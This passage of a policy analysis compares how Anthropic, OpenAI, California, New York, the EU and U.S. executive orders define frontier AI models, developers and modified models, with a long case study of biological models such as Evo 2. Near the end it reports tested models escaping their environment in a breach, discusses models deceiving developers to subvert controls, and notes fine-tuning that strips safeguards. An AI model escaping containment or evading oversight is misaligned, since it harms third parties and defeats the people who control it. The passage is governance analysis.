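Under this condition, Anthropic's duty to pause depends on its lead over rivals, however dangerous the model is. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model with inadequate safeguards. Its lead would support a pause if its nearest rival were far behind, but not if a rival were only a month behind, even though the model would be equally dangerous. Large leads may also be rare, since the top place on Epoch's index changes hands often, though Anthropic could measure its lead in some other way.

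GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it will not follow. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and points out that the new Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects more strongly that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Honesty about the new policy doesn't answer that objection, because those people made their decisions under the old one.

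Anthropic says version 3.2 of its framework, from April 2026, now allows its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These reviews could expose a weak assessment, but the condition about a lead would still apply even if a reviewer confirmed that a model was dangerous.

Google DeepMind faces a similar problem with security. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company acknowledges in its framework that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. A thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal a comparable one from a company with weaker defences.

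Common thresholds would weaken the competitive reason for these exceptions. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not lose business. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike thresholds for hacking or weapons, a perplexity threshold would be based on general predictive ability, so a model could cross it without any particular dangerous skill.

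### Why company thresholds now matter in law

California's S.B. 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a "frontier AI framework" as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". It also defines those risks and specifies which companies must comply, but each company chooses the capability thresholds for its own models. A voluntary promise can therefore become a legal obligation, but its content may differ between companies.

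Companies have a reason to write their frameworks carefully, because a precise threshold makes it easier than a vague one to show that a company broke its own rule. A company can also write one framework for legal purposes and keep a separate, more ambitious one.

OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. The Frontier Governance Framework is the one California requires, while the Preparedness Framework is still, according to OpenAI (2026), the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework follows California's definition of catastrophic risk, so it covers an attack that killed 200 people and caused $5 billion in damage, which would not meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. Partly because of EU requirements, the Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework's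 main categories.

In other respects the legal framework is less demanding. Its highest cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, but omits the instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. The legal framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases involving attempts to get around oversight. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model throughout development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

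Anyone trying to enforce the halt rule under S.B. 53 would therefore have to show that the rule is part of the framework the law requires OpenAI to have. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, which might support that argument. But it also says its internal practices can go beyond legal requirements, and it names only the Frontier Governance Framework as the document California's law requires.

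A company can also change its thresholds. OpenAI promises to review its legal framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. Outsiders can then see that a threshold has changed, but perhaps only after the company has begun applying the new one.

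## General-purpose models or any dangerous model

The companies that publish safety frameworks mostly sell general-purpose models, but a government writing a definition also has to decide whether to include narrow models, such as those that design proteins or DNA. The UK's summit documents treated narrow models in three different ways in the autumn of 2023, and most laws since then have covered only general-purpose models.

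### The three summit texts

The UK government's introduction to the summit defined frontier AI as general-purpose models, but the summit also covered narrow AI "in some cases", where a model could have dangerous capabilities. The government explained that nobody could be certain how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, or how much risk would come from general models using narrow ones as tools. The introduction also called particular uses of general technology "narrow AI systems", which is confusing because a chatbot that answers medical questions is still a general-purpose model.

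The UK government's discussion paper left out AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3, but only because of the paper's limited focus. A diagram in the paper includes narrow AI with dangerous capabilities in the summit's scope, with "AI models for bioengineering" as an example. The diagram excludes low-risk narrow systems and foundation models below the frontier.

The Bletchley Declaration went further and made some narrow models part of the frontier.

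| Text | Does "frontier AI" include narrow models? | Did the text put narrow models within the summit's concerns? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | No | In some cases, if potentially dangerous |
| Discussion paper | No | Yes, if dangerous |
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes, if "relevant" and potentially harmful | Yes, as part of the frontier |

### How to read the Declaration's sentence

In the version the UK government published, the Declaration's definition starts with highly capable general-purpose models that could perform a wide variety of tasks. It then adds, between two dashes, "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The requirement to "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models follows the second dash.

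If the words between the dashes are an aside, this last requirement applies only to general-purpose models. A narrow model then has to be relevant and potentially harmful, but nobody has to compare it with anything. If the requirement applies to both kinds of model, someone has to decide what to compare a narrow model with, and each of the possible answers causes trouble:

- **The best general-purpose models, across all tasks.** No narrow model could pass, since a protein model cannot write a letter or a computer program. The Declaration's addition would have no effect.
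- **The best general-purpose models, at the narrow model's own task.** Many specialised models would pass easily. The comparison would exclude few of them, and the harm condition would do nearly all the work.
- **Other narrow models of the same kind.** Only the best model in each field and its equals would pass. The second-best tool for designing toxins would fall outside the definition, even if it were almost as dangerous as the best.

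Under the last option, the first model of its kind qualifies however weak it is, because it is automatically the most advanced. It could then stop qualifying when somebody builds a better one, even though it has not become any safer.

The first reading is more convincing. The introduction and the discussion paper both apply "match or exceed" only to general-purpose models and include narrow models because they are dangerous. The first reading also doesn't require assuming a comparison that the Declaration never describes.

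Even on this reading, the sentence sets no threshold for how much harm a narrow model must be able to cause, so an image generator that produces convincing fake photographs might qualify. "Relevant" probably refers to the fields that worried the signatories, two of which the Declaration names as cybersecurity and biotechnology. This vagueness matters little in a political declaration that nobody enforces. In a statute, it would be safer to give narrow models their own clause, with a list of harms and no comparison with other models.

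### The American threshold for biological models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 took that approach for biology. Its interim reporting rule (Federal Register, 2023) lowered the threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²³ for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as the order of the letters in DNA or of the amino acids in a protein.

Companies above either threshold would have had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of certain safety tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

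The rule set a clear number but was less clear about who had to report. Its reporting duties applied to "companies", whereas the same section's provision on large computing clusters named companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities". A university or non-profit institute that trained a biological model could therefore have argued that the rule did not cover it.

The rule was also hard to reconcile with the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which covered only models with broad training data and many uses. A model trained only on DNA might fall outside that definition, but its developer apparently still had to report it because the interim rule applied to "any model".

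The term "sequence data" left another gap. A developer that trained a protein-design model mainly on three-dimensional structures could have argued that the lower threshold did not apply, although the model might have much the same capabilities as one trained on sequences.

### Legal tests of generality

California's law has no separate threshold for biology. To count as a foundation model under the law, a model must, among other things, be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. The first condition concerns the developer's aim, and the second concerns what the model can later be adapted to do. Gluck notes that New York's law uses the same test. Neither law specifies how varied the output must be.

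The wording has hardly mattered so far, because the three models that CSIS found above 10²⁶ operations were all general-purpose language models. It will matter if someone trains a biological model at that scale.

The EU needs a more developed test because its threshold for general-purpose models is a thousand times lower. The AI Act requires a model to display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), objects that the guidelines leave "significant generality" undefined and that companies still have to examine each model's capabilities closely.

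The European Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10²³ FLOP plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it believes no other type of output allows such a wide range of capabilities. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission excludes a model that meets it but does only one thing well, and includes a smaller model if its abilities are unusually broad.

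The Commission's examples show how the two steps work:

| Example | Training compute | Meets the indicative criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Language model with a limited range of tasks | 10²² FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribing speech, or turning text into speech | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
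| Composing songs from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, because it can sing words | No, if it does only this well |
| Sharpening images or filling in missing parts | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, according to the Commission | No, if it does only this well |
| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| Modelling the weather | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |

The image-sharpening example does not quite follow from the criterion, which refers to generating images from text. A model that sharpens blurred images need not accept text at all. The Commission excludes such a model either way, but its developer could reasonably wonder which step excluded it.

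Whether a model is general-purpose depends on how well it performs tasks as well as on the range of tasks it can perform. In another of the Commission's examples, a sound-effects model can produce speech, but the speech stops making sense over a short conversation. The model is not general-purpose if it can only produce sound effects competently.

The UK discussion paper called DALL·E 3 narrow, but under the EU guidelines it could be general-purpose if it used enough compute, because it can produce many kinds of visual content. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the guidelines with their earlier draft by the law firm Orrick, shows that the draft's test already included the ability to generate text or images.

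### ESM3 and Evo 2

Two biological models show what these choices mean in practice. ESM3, from EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. It learned by predicting missing amino acids in hundreds of millions of protein sequences, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. Researchers used it to design a fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative, and the protein still glowed when they made it in a laboratory.

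Evo 2's developers, led by the Arc Institute and Nvidia, trained it to predict the next letter of DNA in genomes from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model can predict the effects of mutations, including those in the breast cancer gene BRCA1, without being trained specifically for that task. It can also generate sequences as long as a small genome.

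EvolutionaryScale used about 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3. For Evo 2, the approximation for dense models gives a similar order of magnitude. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Rule | Threshold | ESM3 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, biological models (revoked) | 10²³ | 10 times the threshold | 22 times the threshold |
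| California and New York | 10²⁶, foundation models only | 1% of the threshold | 2% of the threshold |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³, plus language or visual output | Enough compute, but the wrong output | Enough compute, but the wrong output |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵, general-purpose models only | 10% of the threshold | 22% of the threshold |

Evo 2 and ESM3 are both well above the revoked compute threshold for biological models and far below the threshold in California and New York. Evo 2 would need about 45 times as much compute to reach the state threshold, and only then would it matter whether DNA counts as general output. Scientists use "frontier" and "general-purpose" differently from legislators. The Arc Institute's paper *Evo 2* calls the model a "frontier DNA language model". *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language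 models* describes even ESM-1b, an early predecessor of ESM3, as "general-purpose", meaning useful for many protein tasks.

The European result is less certain than it appears in the table. By the Commission's criterion, both models probably belong with the chess and weather models, since they produce biological sequences and cannot hold a conversation. But under the AI Act's preamble, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, "should be considered to display significant generality". Evo 2 fits that description and performs several distinct tasks, though all within biology. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

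If the court did classify Evo 2 as general-purpose, the immediate consequences would be small. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source providers can be exempt from most documentation duties, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. More importantly, the Commission could then consider designating the model as a systemic risk. It can do this only for general-purpose models, so a narrow model remains outside the EU's most heavily regulated class however dangerous it is.

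Evo 2 also shows a weakness in the American rule's use of "primarily". Suppose a developer trained the same 40-billion-parameter model on the original 9.3 trillion DNA letters plus 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Total compute would more than double, to 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But biological data would make up only 48% of the total, so the threshold could rise from 10²³ to 10²⁶ and the model would no longer be covered. A drafter can prevent this by applying the lower threshold to the computation spent on biological data, regardless of what other data the developer uses.

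### The evidence on biological risk

The evidence that narrow biological AI models can produce working designs is stronger than the evidence that they can help someone cause a disaster. The UK discussion paper reported in 2023 that narrow tools could already generate new proteins with simple functions and help engineer biological agents with chosen combinations of properties. It also said that experts disagreed about the size of the risk and that significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained.

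Later results show real progress in design, some of it with modest compute. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports that the first Evo model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion DNA letters. That works out to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 13% of the revoked biological threshold. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how researchers used this family of models to design new genes that work. Genes with related functions often sit near each other in bacterial DNA, so the researchers gave the model a stretch of DNA and had it generate a possible continuation. One version, Evo 1.5, had 50% more training than the original, which is still less than a fifth of the threshold.

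These experiments support the claim that a compute threshold can miss useful biological capabilities, but they do not show that the same models could produce a dangerous pathogen. A new gene or a glowing protein is much simpler than an organism that can survive, spread and cause disease, and someone still has to build and test the design.

A model's training data may be a better guide to its danger than its training compute. Evo 2's developers deliberately excluded viruses that can infect human cells from its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 article on governing biological models before their release, reports that this made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and predicting their properties. The omission is therefore a partial safeguard. Adding the missing data could produce a more worrying model with almost the same training compute, and a rule based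 only on FLOP would not distinguish between the two.

The safeguard is also hard to maintain because Evo 2's developers released its parameters, training code and dataset, so other people can continue its training. The article therefore recommends that evaluations before release consider what a model could plausibly do after training on additional biological data. It also warns that outsiders may be unable to judge models trained on private or state-controlled datasets.

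### Whether to cover narrow models

The case for covering narrow models is that people can misuse a dangerous ability whether or not the model is general-purpose. Governor Newsom made a similar point about small, specialised models when he vetoed S.B. 1047. The cyber test in Executive Order 14409 already covers narrow models. A definition limited to general-purpose models leaves the developers of some of the most relevant biology tools with no duty to test them.

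The first argument against including specialised models is that they could help fewer people. Evo 2, for example, produces DNA sequences that someone without training in biology would have little idea how to use. A general-purpose model can explain a method, answer follow-up questions and help the user work out why an experiment failed. If the main concern is novices, it makes sense to examine general-purpose models first.

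This argument is weaker when the two kinds of model work together. The UK discussion paper noted that general-purpose models could already instruct specialised ones and make them easier to use. California's law partly allows for this, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. A large developer therefore has reason to test whether its chatbot can operate a protein-design tool. The law imposes no matching duty on the tool's developer, and it does not address experts who can use the tool without a chatbot.

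A rule for every narrow biological model would also affect much ordinary research. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a researcher used the smaller version of Evo 2 to help judge which variants of one gene, ACVRL1, contribute to two blood-vessel diseases. The researcher ran the model through Nvidia's online service without training it further. On 39 variants, Evo 2 was worse than several established prediction tools at telling harmful variants from harmless ones. The sample is small, but the result illustrates that a large amount of training compute does not necessarily make a biological model dangerous, or the best at every biological task.

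Other scientists modify such models with very little equipment. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* describes an academic project that adjusted about 3% of the parameters in ESM protein models, using a single H100 chip for each training run. At its peak speed, one such chip would need more than three years to perform 10²³ operations. A threshold at that level would therefore not cover projects like this if it counted only the computation used to modify the models. A rule with no compute minimum could require these scientists to file safety reports for routine work.

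Governments can also act at the point where someone turns a design into physical material. Executive Order 14110 directed officials to develop a framework for synthetic DNA companies to screen orders and customers. Research funders would require grant recipients to buy from companies that followed it. Screening applies to a dangerous order whether a narrow model, a chatbot or a human expert designed the sequence, so it does not depend on a definition of frontier AI.

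But screening depends on recognising dangerous sequences. ESM3's fluorescent protein still fluoresces despite being quite different from any known relative, which suggests that comparing orders with a list of known sequences will not always be enough. Screening would also miss people who buy from companies that do not screen, or who make the DNA themselves. It is a useful second defence, but there is still reason to test the strongest design models.

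A workable definition would keep general-purpose models as its main class and add narrow models only in named fields, with a separate test for each. In biology, the initial check could apply to models trained with at least 10²³ operations on biological data. Models trained on especially dangerous material, such as data on viruses that infect humans, could have a lower threshold or be checked regardless of compute. ESM3 and Evo 2 would then be checked, while chess programs, weather models and most small academic projects would not. Evo 1.5 would still be left out unless its training data qualified it, and the regulator would need biologists who could tell whether that was a mistake.

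## Developers, modified models and powers to change the line

Defining which models a law covers doesn't determine who must comply with it. A law can place duties on the company that trained a model or on one that later modified it, and it can require more of large companies than of small ones. California and New York changed these provisions several times between 2024 and 2026.

### S.B. 1047: compute plus cost

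The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes the alternative performance test in S.B. 1047, which the state's legislators replaced with the $100 million cost test during 2024. They amended the bill five times between 5 June and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces the final text.

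Inside Global Tech explains that the developer had to assess the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. A company would therefore have known its status before the run began.

A rough calculation shows how close the two tests were. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed performs about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million chip-hours. The bill would have covered the model at $2 an hour, when the run costs $112 million, but not at $1.50 an hour, when it costs $84 million. Below about $1.78 an hour, the cost test would have replaced the compute test in determining which models were covered, and each further fall in price would have exempted larger models.

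The bill also treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The cost test would rarely have mattered, because that much computation costs more than $10 million unless the price of a chip-hour falls below about 59 cents. Lighter fine-tuning produced only a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Inside Global Tech's summary instead gives 3 × 10²⁵ operations as the minimum for a derivative.

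From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which were indexed to inflation. It therefore could not have corrected for the effect of falling chip prices.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to selecting models by cost and compute. Besides his often-quoted warning about small, specialised models, he complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

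A legislator could address the complaint about small models by testing capabilities, and the one about sensitive settings by regulating uses. Newsom asked for adaptable rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, but did not choose between these remedies.

### How S.B. 53 replaced cost with revenue

The next year's bill, S.B. 53, began with a simpler test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that had no cost or revenue test and defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

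Once a company qualified, that version's duties applied to its foundation models generally, including those below the compute threshold. The company had to say which models it left out of its safety protocol and explain why they posed no material catastrophic risk. It therefore could not have left out a small but dangerous model without an explanation, which partly answered Newsom's objection.

At the July hearing, the bill's author agreed to also require annual revenue above $100 million, to spare smaller startups. The committee took the figure from a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The committee's second *SB 53* (2025) analysis, dated 11 September, lists the changes later made in response to opponents' concerns. Legislators raised the revenue line to $500 million and applied it only to an upper tier of "large frontier developers". They also limited the duties to models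 above the compute threshold, which excluded leading companies' smaller models.

They also changed the harms that developers had to look for. They widened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, but narrowed its coverage of cyberattacks. The July version included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have covered a gang directing a model step by step. The final version requires the model to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight.

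Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing S.B. 1047. S.B. 53's definition of a frontier model has the same weakness he had criticised in the earlier bill, since it excludes every model below 10²⁶ operations. The legislature concedes in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. The biggest change was a lighter burden on developers, which makes a crude definition easier to accept. S.B. 1047 would have required safety measures and a way to shut a model down, whereas S.B. 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

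### New York's two definitions

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, whose test for a frontier model was close to S.B. 1047's. A model had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), cost more than $100 million in compute.

That version also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute used to distill it cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a twentieth of the main threshold. However, the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a startup that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without taking on any of the duties.

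Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. They repeal the original article, substitute California's definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue threshold, and drop the provision for distilled models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York never applied its first definition, though accounts written before the amendment still describe it.

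### Which duties fall on whom

In both laws, the $500 million revenue line only separates two tiers of duty.

| Duty in California | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one and follow it |
| Report when releasing a model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
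| Internal use | None | Send the state regular summaries of any risk assessments, by default every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Also nothing materially false about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts, and notice of employees' rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
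| Civil penalty | None named | Up to $1 million per violation |

California's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a company below the revenue threshold that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing that penalty. Its employees could still sue over retaliation. New York's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

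New York also requires more in some respects. Every frontier developer must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the new state office's costs.

Under the statute, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train a model, so a cloud provider that merely owns the chips is not one. The Assembly committee's analyses describe this lower tier more loosely, as companies with "access to" enough computing power.

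### What revenue adds and misses

Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff and outside evaluators. It does not depend on chip prices, and auditors already check it. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large corporation from avoiding a revenue threshold by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales of its own.

Revenue measures what a company sells, and a laboratory can train a very powerful model before it sells anything. Suppose an independent laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, spends $2 billion a year on research, and has $20 million in revenue. It trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which costs about $337 million at $2 per chip-hour.

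| Version | Model test | Company test | The laboratory's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047, final text, 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | None | Fully covered |
| S.B. 53, early July 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Must have trained or begun such a model | Fully covered |
| S.B. 53, amendments of 16 July 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $100 million | Not covered |
| S.B. 53, as signed | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the upper tier | Lower tier |
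| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled at a cost over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Fully covered |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the upper tier | Lower tier |

Under current laws, this laboratory would have to publish its model's release date and supported languages, but not an assessment of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish any of this. An investor's revenue would count toward the laboratory's revenue only if that investor controlled the laboratory.

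The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million during 2027 joins the upper tier in 2028, by which time it may have released several models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's switch from compute to revenue as a narrowing of the upper tier, which is clearly right for a laboratory with money but few customers.

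A law can close the gap by covering developers that pass either a revenue or a spending threshold. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. California adopted only a revenue threshold. Anthropic's 2026 draft for Congress kept both alternatives, so it would cover the laboratory in the example.

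### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes selecting which companies to regulate, for instance by their total annual spending on AI research and development. The rules would then govern how those companies conduct that work.

They argue, in part, that many of the dangers do not come from any single model. A company can protect its research secrets badly, let AI systems run too much of its research, or ignore warnings from staff. A rule tied to a finished model covers such conduct only indirectly. A spending threshold is also harder to outgrow than one based on a single training run, because it counts reinforcement learning, synthetic data and experiments wherever the developer does them. And a company usually stays above the threshold from one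 year to the next, while its models are replaced every few months.

The approach would also spare a university or small startup that trained one unusually large model. Financial regulators already do something similar when they supervise a large bank as an institution and also check its individual products.

The obvious objection to a spending threshold for developers is that a company that spends little can still produce a dangerous model. Newsom's complaint about S.B. 1047 applies more strongly to this kind of rule, since even the most capable model would be exempt if its developer were small enough. Distillation and open-weight models make it more likely that a small developer will produce a dangerous model. For now, LawAI prefers compute thresholds.

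A spending trigger also needs an accounting rule. Companies would have to decide whether salaries, chips bought for several years' use, and research on ordinary software count as AI research spending. A group could divide its spending between subsidiaries, so the rule would need an affiliates clause like California's. A large retailer might spend $1 billion a year on AI for its warehouses without training anything resembling a frontier model, so a company-based trigger probably also needs to refer to the kind of model the company builds.

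The early July version of S.B. 53 was a workable compromise between the two. It identified a company by one large training run and then treated the company's foundation models as a group. Anyone worried about small models from leading laboratories could copy that structure and add a spending test instead of the revenue test California chose.

### Selection by signature

The White House accord of September 2026 avoids these questions by covering the six companies that signed it. Anyone can check whether a company is on the list without estimating its computation or seeing its accounts. Such a list also does well on all three criteria in California's law, under which the state should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify.

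A list of signatories covers frontier developers poorly. Any company can stay off it by declining to sign, and the least careful company has the most reason to decline. A new laboratory does not join automatically when it catches up with the signatories, and a signatory that fell far behind would still be on the list. The Seoul commitments of 2024 have the same weakness, although more companies signed them.

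Defining frontier developers as those that have signed a voluntary commitment works best for testing a duty that nobody yet knows how to specify, such as an outside audit. The companies can work out the details with auditors, and legislators can later require every developer above a threshold to follow the resulting rules. As a permanent definition, it would depend entirely on companies' willingness to sign.

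### Who answers for a modified model

California counts the compute a developer uses for later modifications toward a model's training total, so the developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 2 × 10²⁵ more for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model.

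California's law is less clear when a different company makes the modification. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The natural reading is that the person must do that computing itself. This sensibly excludes a hospital group that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model. But if one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 5 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.4 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model, even though neither company has used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer.

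The European Commission's guidelines use a proportion instead. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company that exceeds the cutoff when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full duties for systemic risk.

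The table shows whether the modifying company would take on a developer's duties under each rule.

| Original training | Added by another company | S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | S.B. 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No, since a third is 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Unclear, as the original was not a covered model | Probably not | Yes, since a third is 3 × 10²⁵ |

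Because the threshold is a proportion of the original model's training compute, the larger that model is, the more compute someone can use to modify it without becoming responsible. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, another company could add almost 10²⁶ FLOP, several times GPT-4's estimated training compute, and the original provider would still be the only one.

None of the three rules covers a low-compute modification that removes a model's safeguards. Someone with an open-weight model can train it to answer questions it used to refuse, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. A threshold low enough to cover this would also cover thousands of harmless adaptations. It would be better to require the original developer to assess, before release, what its model could do after such changes. A law could separately forbid deliberately removing protections against mass-casualty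 weapons, regardless of the compute used.

California requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of one of its own models. The statute does not define the phrase. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a version qualifies, so each can set its own test. Smaller frontier developers do not have to explain how they decide.

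### Models that nobody has released

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI was still testing. A definition limited to products on the market would not have covered them, even though the breach had already done damage.

California defines a frontier model by how much computation went into training it, whether or not it is released. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run. OpenAI has not published the training compute for the models in the breach, so it is unclear whether they met the definition. If they did, OpenAI's framework had to cover catastrophic risk from their internal use, including the risk that a model would get around oversight.

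OpenAI would not have had to issue a transparency report, because that duty begins when a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party. Giving it to outside experts mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. This exception encourages testing before release, but it may leave the public knowing nothing about a model while its behaviour is least understood.

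Nor is it clear that the breach was a "critical safety incident" that OpenAI had to report to the state. The statute lists four kinds:

- **Access to the model's weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to them, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results. The attack on Hugging Face went in the other direction.
- **Catastrophic harm.** This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one of the listed causes. Nothing known about the breach comes close.
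- **Loss of control.** The models did escape their test environment, but the statute requires death or bodily injury.
- **Deceiving the developer.** The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour.

The last category is the closest. The exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not whether models would deceive it. But a model can break out of a test environment by exploiting a software flaw without deceiving anyone.

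The answer would have been easier under the July 2025 version of the bill, whose loss-of-control category included "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. The cost of investigating and repairing a break-in could well have met that test. Legislators later limited the categories to incidents that cause actual harm, and removed financial harm from this one. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

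New York copied the same four categories, though its law was not yet in force. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission early about a large model, since the notice can come long before the model is on sale.

To cover an accident like this one, a drafter should define the class by training and attach different duties to training, internal use and release. The reporting duty should apply to any escape from a test environment that reaches someone else's computers, even if no one is hurt.

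### Powers to change the line

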